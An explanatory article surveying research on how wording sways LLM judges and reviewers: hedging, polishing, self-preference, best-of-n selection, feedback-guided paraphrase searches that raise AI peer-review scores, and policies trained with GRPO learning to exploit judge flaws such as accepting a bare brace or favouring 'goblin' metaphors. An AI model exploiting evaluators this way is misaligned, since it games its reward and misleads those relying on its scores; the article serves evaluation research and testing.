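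GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confidently written versions slightly above the originals, Claude and Gemini scored them below, and the other two reviewers showed no significant difference.

The native and non-native versions help explain this disagreement. Opus wrote those too, with about the same confidence as the originals, and every reviewer's average scores for them are within about 0.1 points of its average for the confident version. Gemini, for example, scored all three more than half a point below the originals. The differences from the originals therefore seem to come mostly from Opus rewriting the paper at all, rather than from the extra confidence.

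All six reviewers gave lower scores to heavily hedged text. The originals contain 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, so the cautious versions are much further from ordinary academic prose. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions, scores fell with all three reviewers they tested. Removing boosters made a significant difference only with Claude. Adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered scores, perhaps because the edits followed simple dictionary rules and a sentence with both "clearly" and "may" reads oddly.

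*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work in which reward models also scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative rewards. A policy that hedges heavily could therefore gain reward by hedging less, but one that already writes plainly would probably gain little by adding "certainly".

#### Whether the meaning stayed the same

The versions were very close to the originals in embedding similarity, scoring at least 0.997, but Belem and colleagues' edits showed that such scores barely change when a text's certainty does. On a separate measure of factual consistency, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. The cautious versions' score rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed hedges and boosters from the comparison.

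Macharla Vasu and colleagues print sample rewrites of text from their own paper, and some of these change the meaning. The confident version turns a requirement, that a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content", into a claim that it "preserves the scientific content". In the cautious version, "evaluate" becomes "attempt to assess". A reviewer could reasonably respond to such changes, though not necessarily by marking the cautious version down, since the same evidence supports a modest claim better than a bold one.

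Short factual answers make a cleaner test because a hedge does not change whether the answer is correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers and gave the judges a reference answer. Llama 3 8B accepted 95 percent of GPT-4's correct answers in plain wording, 90 percent with expressions of certainty and 48 percent with hedges. For Llama 3 70B, hedging lowered the figure from 95 to 92 percent. These judges are old, and the larger one was much less affected, so the effect may be a different size in current models.

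#### Whether people share the preference

Human graders in that study judged answers on correctness, regardless of how confidently they were worded. Confidence has more influence on people who can't check an answer. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that participants relied too much on confidently worded answers in every language tested. If annotators often can't verify the answers they compare, their choices could teach a reward model to favour confidence.

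An LLM reviewer can agree closely with human scores and still favor confident wording. On the original papers, Claude's scores were closer to the average human score than an individual human reviewer's were (0.882 against 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement). But Claude also had the most one-sided preference for confident wording of the six reviewers, at about seven papers to one.

An evaluator whose results are stable when its instructions are reworded can still score a text differently when that text is reworded. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested Claude on 126 of the papers with the standard reviewing prompt and two shorter ones, and the confident version scored 0.4 points higher under all three. When explicitly told to weigh linguistic style, Claude showed a new preference, scoring the native version higher on 44 percent of papers and the non-native version higher on 10 percent.

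### Polishing by a language model

Polishing changes many features of a text at once, including its grammar, vocabulary and organisation. In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping content such as the reported results. With 40 percent polishing, the average score from LLM reviewers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10. The acceptance threshold was 6, so a paper with the average score would still have been rejected, but polishing could get a paper just below the threshold accepted.

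*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger rise of 0.45 points, but the rewriting model had seen the first AI review and may have answered its objections as well as changing the style. Gemini scored the papers that Opus rewrote well below the originals, so rewriting by one model does not always raise the score another model gives. This result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because Opus was instructed to use particular styles, not to improve the paper. It does suggest that the gain from polishing depends on the rewriter, the instructions and the reviewer.

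#### Human reactions to polished papers

Li and colleagues also asked people to compare human-authored papers with papers on the same topics that a model had written in full, including predicted experimental results. Annotators preferred the human-authored paper in 57 percent of judgments and the model's in 33 percent. The researchers chose the 15 pairs on which LLM reviewers most favoured the model's paper, so the test shows that people and LLM reviewers can disagree sharply on selected cases. It doesn't show that people dislike polishing, because the model wrote whole papers instead of rewording existing ones.

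Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, tested polishing more directly. They had GPT-3.5 improve passages from language-processing papers, then asked 20 researchers in the field to compare 200 of the polished passages with the originals. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the polished version, the average preference was 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement, 0.12 for authenticity and 0.08 for trustworthiness, which was not significantly different from zero.

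Human readers therefore share some of the preference for polished text, and an evaluator could fairly give it more credit for clarity. The results give little support for scoring it higher on soundness. Testers can check which scores rise after polishing if the evaluator reports them separately. With only an overall score, it is harder to tell fair credit for clarity from an unearned gain from rewording.

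#### Polished peer reviews

*Judging a Review by its Cover* tests whether metrics of review quality favour polished reviews. The metrics are supposed to measure substance, such as how deeply a review analyses the paper or whether its advice is usable. The researchers scored 674 human reviews, and about six language-model rewrites of each, on 29 metrics from four earlier systems. They used GPT-5 mini as the main judge and repeated the analysis with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

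The researchers applied two tests to each metric. A metric counted as sensitive if rewriting shifted its scores systematically up or down, and as robust if they could show that

|mean shift| < 0.2 × standard deviation of the shifts

Twenty-three metrics were sensitive and seven were robust. One of the seven had a detectable shift, but it was small enough to count as robust. With Gemini as the judge, 24 of the 29 metrics received the same classification.

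Noisy metrics meet the robustness limit more easily, because a larger standard deviation allows a larger average shift. For the metric that counts a review's insights, the limit was about one insight. The analysis also treats the rewrites of one review as independent, which overstates the significance of the smaller shifts. The largest shifts are too big for this to matter. Comprehensiveness, for example, rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, almost one standard deviation of the shifts.

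Whether rewriting raised or lowered scores depended on how the metric worked. Three of the four metrics generally scored the rewrites higher, and the overall score in RottenReviews rose by 5.6 points out of 100. The fourth, ScholarPeer, scores a review by comparing it with a human-written one, and its score for analytical depth fell by 1.2 points out of 10. The researchers suggest that rewriting may have made the reviews seem less similar to the human reference. All four metrics used the same judge and the same rewrites, so a policy trained on RottenReviews could learn to polish its reviews, while one trained on ScholarPeer could learn to avoid that style.

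The rewrites mostly kept the meaning. Annotators checked 50 pairs, and 94 percent of their judgments were that both versions would give an author equivalent feedback. But polishing can also add substance. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives an example in which a model asked only to polish a review added a technical point about bias in a gradient estimate. Some of the rise in scores may be fair, since a politer review with the same criticisms may be more constructive, although politeness is a poor reason to call it more comprehensive. The annotators judged only whether the content was the same, so it is unclear whether human experts would also score the rewrites higher.

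### Judges that favour their own text

Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to favour text it wrote itself. If the judge is responding to style, another model could raise its scores by imitating the judge's style. But the judge may also favour its own answer because that answer is better, or because the judge repeats a mistake it made when answering.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied cases in which a judge model's own answer was wrong and a competitor's was right. Models read a long passage, chose one of four answers to a question about it and explained their choice. Each judge then compared its own answer and explanation with another model's, in both orders, and the researchers dropped comparisons if the verdict changed with the order. Separately, the researchers asked each judge which answer it had written. Judges were more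 likely to prefer a wrong answer if they identified it as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

#### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng had a different model replace two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms to make the judge's text harder to recognise. The table gives results for four of the nine judges they tested. The first two columns show how often each judge chose the competitor's correct answer over its own wrong one.

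| Judge | Correct choices, original (%) | Correct choices, two words replaced (%) | Own text identified, original (%) | Own text identified, two words replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

The judge's answer is always wrong here, so anything that makes its explanation less appealing would improve these results. To check whether the synonyms had made the text worse, the researchers asked thirty annotators to compare 500 original and altered explanations. The annotators found no difference in quality. Replacing words also changed judges' preferences less when they compared answers by two other models. The synonyms seem to have preserved the meaning, and human readers did not react to them as the judges did.

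The benefit shrinks when cases where the judge's own answer was right are included. Overall accuracy then rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, including a 2.8-point drop for DeepSeek V3. A judge that favours its own text less will correct some errors and make some new ones.

#### Rewriting the competitor's answer in the judge's style

Style alone does not seem to explain why judges favour their own answers. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers sounded like the judge. The judges then became better at identifying their own answer and favoured it more often, even though that answer was wrong.

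Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles match, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with. When judging, it presumably repeats the error it made when answering the question. Alternatively, models may paraphrase an argument less faithfully when they disagree with its conclusion, in which case the paraphrasing weakened the competitor's argument as well as changing its style.

When the competitor's answer in this experiment took on the style that the judge was expected to favour, the judge chose it less often. Copying a judge's style is therefore not a reliable way to get an answer chosen, at least when the judge disagrees with the content.

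Another of their experiments does suggest that style matters to stronger judges. The researchers paired the competitor's correct answer with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong answer with one written by the competitor. The three strongest of the five main judges then chose the correct answer more often, while the two weaker ones chose it less often. However, the judge's explanations may also have been better arguments.

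#### How much self-preference remains after a control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most measured self-preference has nothing to do with authorship. A question that a model answers wrongly is often one that it also judges badly, so it may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. For each question that judge J got wrong, they found another model K that also got it wrong, and compared both wrong answers with the same correct answer R:

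self-preference = P(J votes for its own answer over R) − P(J votes for K's answer over R)

Without the subtraction, every vote for the judge's own wrong answer counts as bias. Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, including Mahbub and Feng's reading test, which they ran with three of the original judges.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer (%) | Votes for other models' wrong answers (%) | Difference (points) |
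|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.0 | 36.5 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3 | 28.8 | +6.5 |

Only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers. Across all the experiments, which covered 37,448 evaluation pairs, the control accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference.

Some effects were much larger than that average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B kept a self-preference of 19 points and Llama 3.3 70B kept 23, although each figure comes from fewer than 60 questions. The control may also remove a real effect of wording. If judges favour a style that many language models share, they will favour K's answer for the same reason they favour their own, and the subtraction will cancel that preference. Excluding models from the judge's own family made little difference, but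 models from different families can write alike.

#### Weighing the two accounts

The two studies are compatible because Roytburg and colleagues measure how large self-preference is, while Mahbub and Feng measure how it responds to changes in wording. The control gives the better estimate of its size and suggests that the uncorrected figures are far too high. It does not explain why replacing two words affected judges more when the words were in their own text. That result is still good evidence that wording contributes to self-preference, but it doesn't show that wording accounts for most of it. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had no overall preference for their own wrong answers, so any improvement in their accuracy after the synonym swaps needs another explanation.

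Other studies also suggest that self-preference has more than one cause. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges scored selections instead of written answers, which removed most differences in style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

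In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested written medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, even when the authors' identities were hidden. Revealing the identities reduced this bias by only about 8 percent. The comparison doesn't show whether judges favored their own style or their own beliefs, since a judge that recommends a treatment in its answer is likely to approve of that recommendation when ranking.

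Judges may also favour text that is more predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge, as measured by perplexity. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, self-preference nearly disappeared on medical questions, with a ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, so predictability does not fully explain self-preference.

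Self-preference distorts a leaderboard more directly than it distorts training. On a leaderboard, the judge may compare its own answers with other models'. In GRPO, a bonus shared by every answer in a group cancels out, so self-preference affects training only when some of the policy's answers get a larger bonus than others, for example because they sound more like the judge's own.

### The effects compared

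The effect sizes in this table come from different scales and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the effects. None of the figures comes from a deliberate search for high-scoring wordings.

| Rewording | Direction | Size | Evaluators tested | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious instead of confident wording in papers | Lower | 0.14 to 0.78 points out of 10 | Six LLM reviewers | Hedges can weaken the claims; one model wrote all versions |
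| Confident wording instead of the original | Mixed | −0.55 to +0.12 points out of 10 | The same six | Other effects of rewriting by Opus |
| Native instead of non-native English | No consistent direction | About 0.1 points or less out of 10 | The same six | The differences in style were subtle |
| Hedges added to correct short answers | Lower | 3 and 47 points fewer accepted | Llama 3 70B and 8B | Old judges; hedges change the stated confidence |
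| Model polishing of papers | Higher | +0.25 points out of 10 | LLM reviewers in *LLM-REVal* | Polishing may change content; clarity deserves some credit |
| Model polishing of peer reviews | Depends on the metric | +5.6 out of 100 to −1.2 out of 10 | GPT-5 mini, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a check | Changes in tone; comparison with a human reference |
| Two synonyms in the judge's own wrong answer | Judge favours it less | 3 to 7 points more correct choices | Four of nine LLM judges | Gains partly offset when the judge's answer is right |
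| Competitor's answer paraphrased by the judge | Judge favours its own answer more | Reverses the benefit of the synonyms | Five LLM judges | Shared beliefs; possibly unfaithful paraphrases |

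## What is gained by choosing the best-scoring wording

The average effect of a rewording understates what someone can gain by scoring several wordings and keeping the best, because that gain also depends on how widely the scores vary.

### How the best of n rises above the average

Suppose an answer has many equivalent wordings, and an evaluator's scores for them follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. For n independently drawn wordings, the average highest score is

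expected best score = m + c(n) × s

c(n) = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The mathematician John D. Cook shows how to evaluate the integral numerically. The table applies it to an invented answer on a ten-point scale, with m = 6.0 and s = 0.5.

| Wordings tried | c(n) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.00 |
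| 4 | 1.03 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.62 |

The content is the same in every row. If the pass mark were 7, only about 2 percent of the wordings would pass, but someone who tried 100 of them would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that did.

The gain grows slowly with the number of attempts, since going from 10 wordings to 100 adds only about one standard deviation. It is proportional to s, so halving an evaluator's sensitivity to wording reduces the gain from 100 attempts more than limiting people to 10 attempts would. A tester can estimate s roughly by scoring ten wordings and dividing the span of the scores by 3.1. The span should be about 3.1 standard deviations because the worst wording falls as far below the mean as the best rises above it.

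Real scores fit these assumptions only loosely. An answer that already scores 9.5 has little room to rise, and a judge that gives whole numbers will produce many ties. One model's paraphrases also tend to resemble each other, so their scores may vary less than those of all possible wordings. But if a rare phrase earns several extra points, the normal distribution underestimates the gain from a long search. A search that uses earlier scores to choose new wordings can also raise the average score of the wordings it tries, so its gain can exceed the formula's estimate.

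### Separating a real effect from a lucky score

The highest-scoring wording is usually one that the evaluator prefers and that also got a lucky score. Let w be the standard deviation of the wordings' true average scores, and e the standard deviation of the noise in a single score. If both are normally distributed, the variance ratio from Gao and colleagues' toy case gives the share of the gain that is real:

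measured gain = c(n) × √(w² + e²)

real gain = measured gain × w² / (w² + e²)

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same split for systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep the best. "Winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

Noise can easily be larger than the effect of wording. Yagubyan found that a judge's repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. The next table is for choosing the best of ten wordings, with that figure for e and an invented value of 0.3 for w.

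| Calls to the evaluator per wording | Measured gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

When each wording is scored only once, four fifths of the apparent gain from choosing the best-scoring one is luck. Scoring each wording more times makes the apparent gain smaller but the real gain larger, because the chosen wording is more likely to be one that the evaluator consistently scores highly.

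To measure the real gain, a tester discards the scores used for selection and rescores the winner with new calls. The original wording must be rescored too if its old score influenced the choice. In the first row, a winner that appeared to score 7.03 would average 6.21 on rescoring. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) describes fresh evaluation as the usual remedy when developers select the best of several models. It also shows that reusing the old scores can be safe when testing whether a later update beats the selected model, because an inflated score for that model makes the test less likely to report a false improvement. The same inflation could hide a real improvement.

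A step-by-step search that keeps every change that raises the measured score can accumulate rewordings that lower the true score. Suppose a rewording lowers the true score by 0.6 points, and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.6. The rewording will still appear to be an improvement about 16 percent of the time. In those cases, the measured change overstates the true change by about 0.9 points on average, according to the formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

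Rescoring removes the luck, but the tester still has to check that the winning paraphrase kept the original meaning.

### A search over paraphrased abstracts

In January 2026, Kaneko measured the effect of searching for favourable wordings, using 128 rejected papers from each of five 2025 conferences (ACL, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI). GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed the papers. Five models, including those three, reworded only the abstracts, within the limits on similarity and fluency described earlier. In the guided search, the rewording model was given the scores of earlier paraphrases before writing new ones. The full search covered up to 256 paraphrases per paper, with eight reviews of each.

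| Version of the ICLR abstracts | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 4.6 |
| Feedback-guided paraphrase | 5.2 to 6.4 |

The range in the last row covers different rewording models and inputs. Guided paraphrasing raised the score by 1.0 to 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for ordinary paraphrasing, and it raised average scores at all five conferences. The paper's text and the caption of its results table contradict each other on whether the search did better when the rewording model saw the whole paper or only the abstract, so this comparison is unreliable.

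#### What the ordinary paraphrases show

Interpreting the gap between ordinary and guided paraphrasing requires knowing how Kaneko chose the ordinary paraphrases. Kaneko describes this baseline as sampling the same number of paraphrases as the guided search, but that description leaves unclear whether the baseline score is their average or the score of the best one.

If 4.6 is the average score, selection alone could explain the guided results. The best of 256 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if scores varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 points, picking the best wording would give 5.2 to 6.4 without any feedback. If 4.6 is instead the score of the best of 256, selecting from ordinary paraphrases gains little, and most of the rise comes from using feedback to write new ones. Kaneko's conclusion that feedback is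 important follows only if 4.6 is the best-of-256 score.

It is also unclear how much of the gain is luck. The reported scores are averages of three reviewer runs, while the search used eight reviews per candidate, which suggests that Kaneko rescored the winners. But in a separate analysis of the reviews' content, every case scored higher after the search. Unless the real effect is very large, some scores should fall when noisy reviewers score the papers again, so this analysis may have reused the scores that picked the winners.

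#### Whether the meaning survived

Three doctoral students compared 64 of the rewritten abstracts with their originals. They rated equivalence from 0 to 2, where 2 meant the same meaning and 1 meant that some claims or details had changed. Guided paraphrases averaged 1.7, about the same as ordinary ones. A method built to bypass models' safety rules averaged about 0.6, but it was not required to preserve meaning. The guided paraphrases also read as naturally as the ordinary ones.

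If none of the ratings was 0, an average of 1.7 means that more than a quarter of them recorded some change in meaning. The similar average for ordinary paraphrases shows that the search didn't change meaning more often, but it could have selected changes that favoured the paper. An ordinary paraphraser might strengthen one claim and weaken another, while a search would keep the abstract with the stronger claim if the reviewer scored it higher. The ratings can't show whether this happened, because they measured only how much the meaning had changed.

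Kaneko also compared the models' ICLR scores with those from the human reviewers. The models scored the original papers 0.4 points lower than people had, and the guided versions 0.9 to 1.9 points higher, depending on the rewording model. The human reviewers had read only the originals, so this doesn't show how people would have scored the reworded abstracts.

#### Transfer to other reviewers

Scoring the selected abstracts with a different model helps check for luck, because the new reviewer's noise did not influence the selection. Averaged over the five conferences, which use different scales, the original papers scored 2.7. The selected versions scored 4.2 to 4.5 with the reviewer used in the search and 3.2 to 3.8 with other reviewers, so about half of the gain transferred.

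The half of the gain that transferred to other reviewers is the study's best evidence that the search found more than lucky scores. It could come from a style that several reviewers favour or from a change in meaning. The rest could be luck or one reviewer's preference. Scores also tended to be higher when the same model reworded and reviewed the abstract, which fits the self-preference described earlier. Keeping the reviewing model's identity secret would reduce the gain but not remove it.

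#### Detecting the search and rewording the submission

Kaneko looked for signs of the search in the reviews. Reviews with larger score gains had wording that was slightly harder for a language model to predict, and their content differed more from the reviews of the original papers. How positive a review sounded had little relation to the gain, so a high score with a lukewarm review might be a warning sign.

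These are weak signals for a conference to use. Kaneko compared each review with a review of the original abstract, but a conference would receive only the selected version. The conference would have to distinguish a slight rise in perplexity from the ordinary variation between reviews of different papers.

Paraphrasing the selected abstract again before review removed some of the gain in score, but not all of it. Paraphrasing randomly chosen paragraphs elsewhere in the paper also helped, though less, and the effect grew as the number of paragraphs rose from one to ten. Since this left the selected abstract unchanged, some of its advantage seems to have depended on the surrounding text.

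A conference would have to reword honest papers too, since it wouldn't know which authors had searched for high-scoring wording. Belem and colleagues' results suggest that rewording would make some claims in those papers stronger or weaker. As a precaution, the conference could give the reworded text only to the AI reviewer and keep the author's version for human readers.

### Results from a smaller search

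*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* tested a smaller search, usually of about 20 new abstracts per paper. The researchers used 80 rejected conference papers and compared eight reviews of each original with eight of the selected version. With the best of three rewriting strategies, more than 60 percent of papers scored higher, and about 38 percent scored significantly higher.

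The 60 percent figure is weak evidence. If the researchers chose the best strategy after the final reviews, at least one of three versions exactly as good as the original would outscore it 75 percent of the time by chance, ignoring ties. The 38 percent figure is stronger, since three tests at the 5 percent level would produce a false success for at most 15 percent of papers. But only one of the strategies required the rewrite to keep the same meaning. Another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and the third strengthened the paper's claims, so the combined result doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone.

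Among papers whose scores rose significantly, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. These averages leave out all other papers, so they overstate what a typical author would gain. The same selection complicates the transfer results, in which fewer papers improved significantly with a different reviewer but those that did gained about as much. With only eight reviews before and after, a small rise rarely reaches significance, so the papers that reach it will show large gains even if the average effect has shrunk.

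On 20 papers from *Nature Communications*, the success rate was 20 percent with Gemini and 5 percent with GPT. The GPT rate represents one paper, the number expected by chance from a test at the 5 percent level. Rewording the abstract may have had less effect here because it is a smaller share of these longer papers.

Rewording succeeded for more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer first rated below 4, compared with fewer than 30 percent of those rated from 4 to 7. Low-rated papers have more room to rise, and some may have been rated low at first by chance. Averaging eight reviews reduces the effect of chance but doesn't eliminate it.

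The researchers also tried about 17 times the usual search budget on one paper for which the standard search had found no significant improvement. The gain rose from about 0.5 points to 1.5. Random sampling would produce a much smaller increase, because going from 20 candidates to 200 raises c(n) only from 1.87 to 2.75. The larger search may have done better because it built on its earlier successes and scored each candidate more often. A result from one paper can't show how much a larger budget usually helps.

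### Small average effects and large selected ones

Rewriting a text without choosing the best-scoring version can have almost no average effect on its score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, made 12 kinds of stylistic change to 120 ICLR papers, using two rewriting models and five AI reviewers. Under the standard reviewing prompt, the average score changed by only 0.003 points because increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Emphasizing a paper's reported evidence more strongly raised scores by 0.20 points on average, while presenting its novelty more cautiously lowered them by 0.34.

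More elaborate rewriting also gained little without selection. Combining all six favourable changes raised the average score by 0.29 points with Claude Opus 4.8 as the rewriter and by 0.02 with GPT-5.5. A second rewrite guided by a review scored slightly lower on average than one written without a review.

This doesn't contradict Kaneko's result, because Kaneko's search scored many versions and kept the best, whereas the rewriting model produced one guided rewrite from one written review. The rewriting model also wrote that review itself, and it usually wasn't the model that gave the final score. The studies used different reviewers and changed different amounts of text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of selection.

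Best-of-n usually chooses among answers that differ in content as well as wording. In the earlier example of a policy late in training, content accounted for 14 percent of a score advantage. The best of ten answers in that example would score 0.83 points above average, but only 0.11 of those points would come from better content.

A judge can agree fairly well with people overall and still be poor at this kind of selection. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer it scored highest achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice. With normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.27 should achieve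 27 percent. Ties may explain the shortfall, since the judge gave equal scores in 67 percent of comparisons.

Gao and colleagues found that trying more answers can eventually make the chosen one worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, average true quality either moves in one direction as the number of answers, n, grows or changes direction only once. Where quality rises and then falls, a developer can use a gold evaluator to find the best n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes the scores more pessimistic.

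A tester should run the selection with the same number of candidate wordings that the system will use, then rescore the winners. Suppose one evaluator gives every wording a 6, and another gives half of them a 5 and half a 7. Both have the same average over single paraphrases, but with ten wordings to choose from, the second would almost always give the winner a 7. The average therefore can't replace this test.

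## What policies learn to write when trained against an evaluator

Training against an evaluator changes the policy, so a high-scoring wording that first appeared by chance can become one the policy produces regularly. Best-of-n sampling has to search for such wording again on every question because it doesn't change the policy.

### How GRPO reinforces a phrasing

Three things have to happen before GRPO reinforces a phrasing:

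1. The policy writes it. GRPO learns from the policy's own answers, so a phrasing that never appears earns nothing, however highly the evaluator would score it.
2. The evaluator over-scores it, giving the answer more credit than its content deserves.
3. The answer outscores the others in its group.

The update then makes every token in that answer more likely, including the phrasing. The policy uses the phrasing more often in later steps, which gives the evaluator more chances to over-score it. This increase stops once nearly every answer in a group has the phrasing, because a bonus they all share cancels out.

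The advantage over the rest of the group is easy to calculate when the evaluator only accepts or rejects. Let q be the share of all answers to a question that it accepts, and f the share it accepts of answers with a certain pattern. An accepted answer scores 1 − q above the average and a rejected one scores q below it, so the pattern's average lead is f(1 − q) − (1 − f)q, which simplifies to f − q. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

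average normalised reward = (f − q) / √( q(1 − q) )

Whether training reinforces a pattern that exploits a flaw in the judge depends on how often the judge already accepts the policy's answers. Suppose the judge accepts answers with the pattern 60 percent of the time. On hard questions, where it accepts 20 percent of all answers, the pattern's average normalized advantage is +1.0. On easy questions, where it accepts 65 percent, the average is −0.1, so training discourages the pattern.

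A policy can learn to exploit an evaluator without intending to deceive anyone or having any idea how the evaluator works. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward used to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI later audited, that reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problems. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin".

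The habit also spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI later found many examples with these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which would have strengthened the habit.

A goblin metaphor adds little to an answer's substance, so using one is close to a pure wording habit. But the reward was for playfulness, which the metaphor does add, so the answers may have deserved some of the extra reward. The 76.2 percent figure also shows only the direction of the preference, not its size.

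Slight human preferences may start the same process. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The version Meta had trained on preferences and instructions used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the base version. The researchers then asked people to choose between two abstracts of similar length on the same subject, one with many words like "underscore" and one with few. People picked the abstract with many in 52.4 percent of 4,039 choices.

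A reward model that matched this preference exactly would give the favoured abstract a bonus of log(52.4/47.6), or about 0.10 points. In the earlier formula with β = 0.1, that bonus would multiply the abstract's odds by 2.6. The experiment doesn't prove that preferences caused the rise in "underscore", since Meta's instruction training may have contributed. The paired abstracts also came from separate generations and may have differed in more than vocabulary.

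### Predicting which loophole a policy finds first

An evaluator may have many flaws, and a policy will not exploit them all. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether a developer can predict before training which flaw the policy will exploit first. Their policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B, solved mathematics problems, and its only reward came from a judge that compared its answers with the correct ones. Some judges accept strings that contain no answer, such as a single opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct.

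A pattern's exposure is the expected number of answers per training step that contain it and wrongly earn a reward:

exposure = 256 × p × f

Here p is the policy's rate of producing the pattern, f is the judge's false-acceptance rate for it, and 256 is the number of answers per step (32 problems with eight answers each). The table shows two hypothetical patterns.

| Pattern | Policy's rate | False-acceptance rate | Rewarded answers per step |
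|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 50% | 5.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |

A tester who examined only the judge would worry more about B, but the policy would collect rewards from A more than four times as fast as from B.

The policy almost never produced such strings by itself. Lyu and colleagues found 19 in 174,760 answers, an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every one. They therefore planted 14 patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with such strings. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They rotated these shares between runs so that a pattern's rate could change while the judge's weakness to it stayed the same.

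The study has 36 main runs of 300 steps each, including three controls without planted strings. A pattern counted as exploited when judge-accepted wrong answers of that type rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, and the table compares ways of predicting it. The last column covers 24 of the runs and gives the chance that a measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, where random guessing would score 0.5.

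| Measure taken before training | First exploited pattern identified | Chance of correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Exposure adjusted for difficulty | 12 of 12 | 0.993 |
| False-acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The false-acceptance rate alone separates dangerous patterns from harmless ones fairly well, but it often fails to identify which pattern the policy exploits first. In 5 of the 12 runs, the pattern exploited first was neither the one with the highest false-acceptance rate nor the one the policy produced most often.

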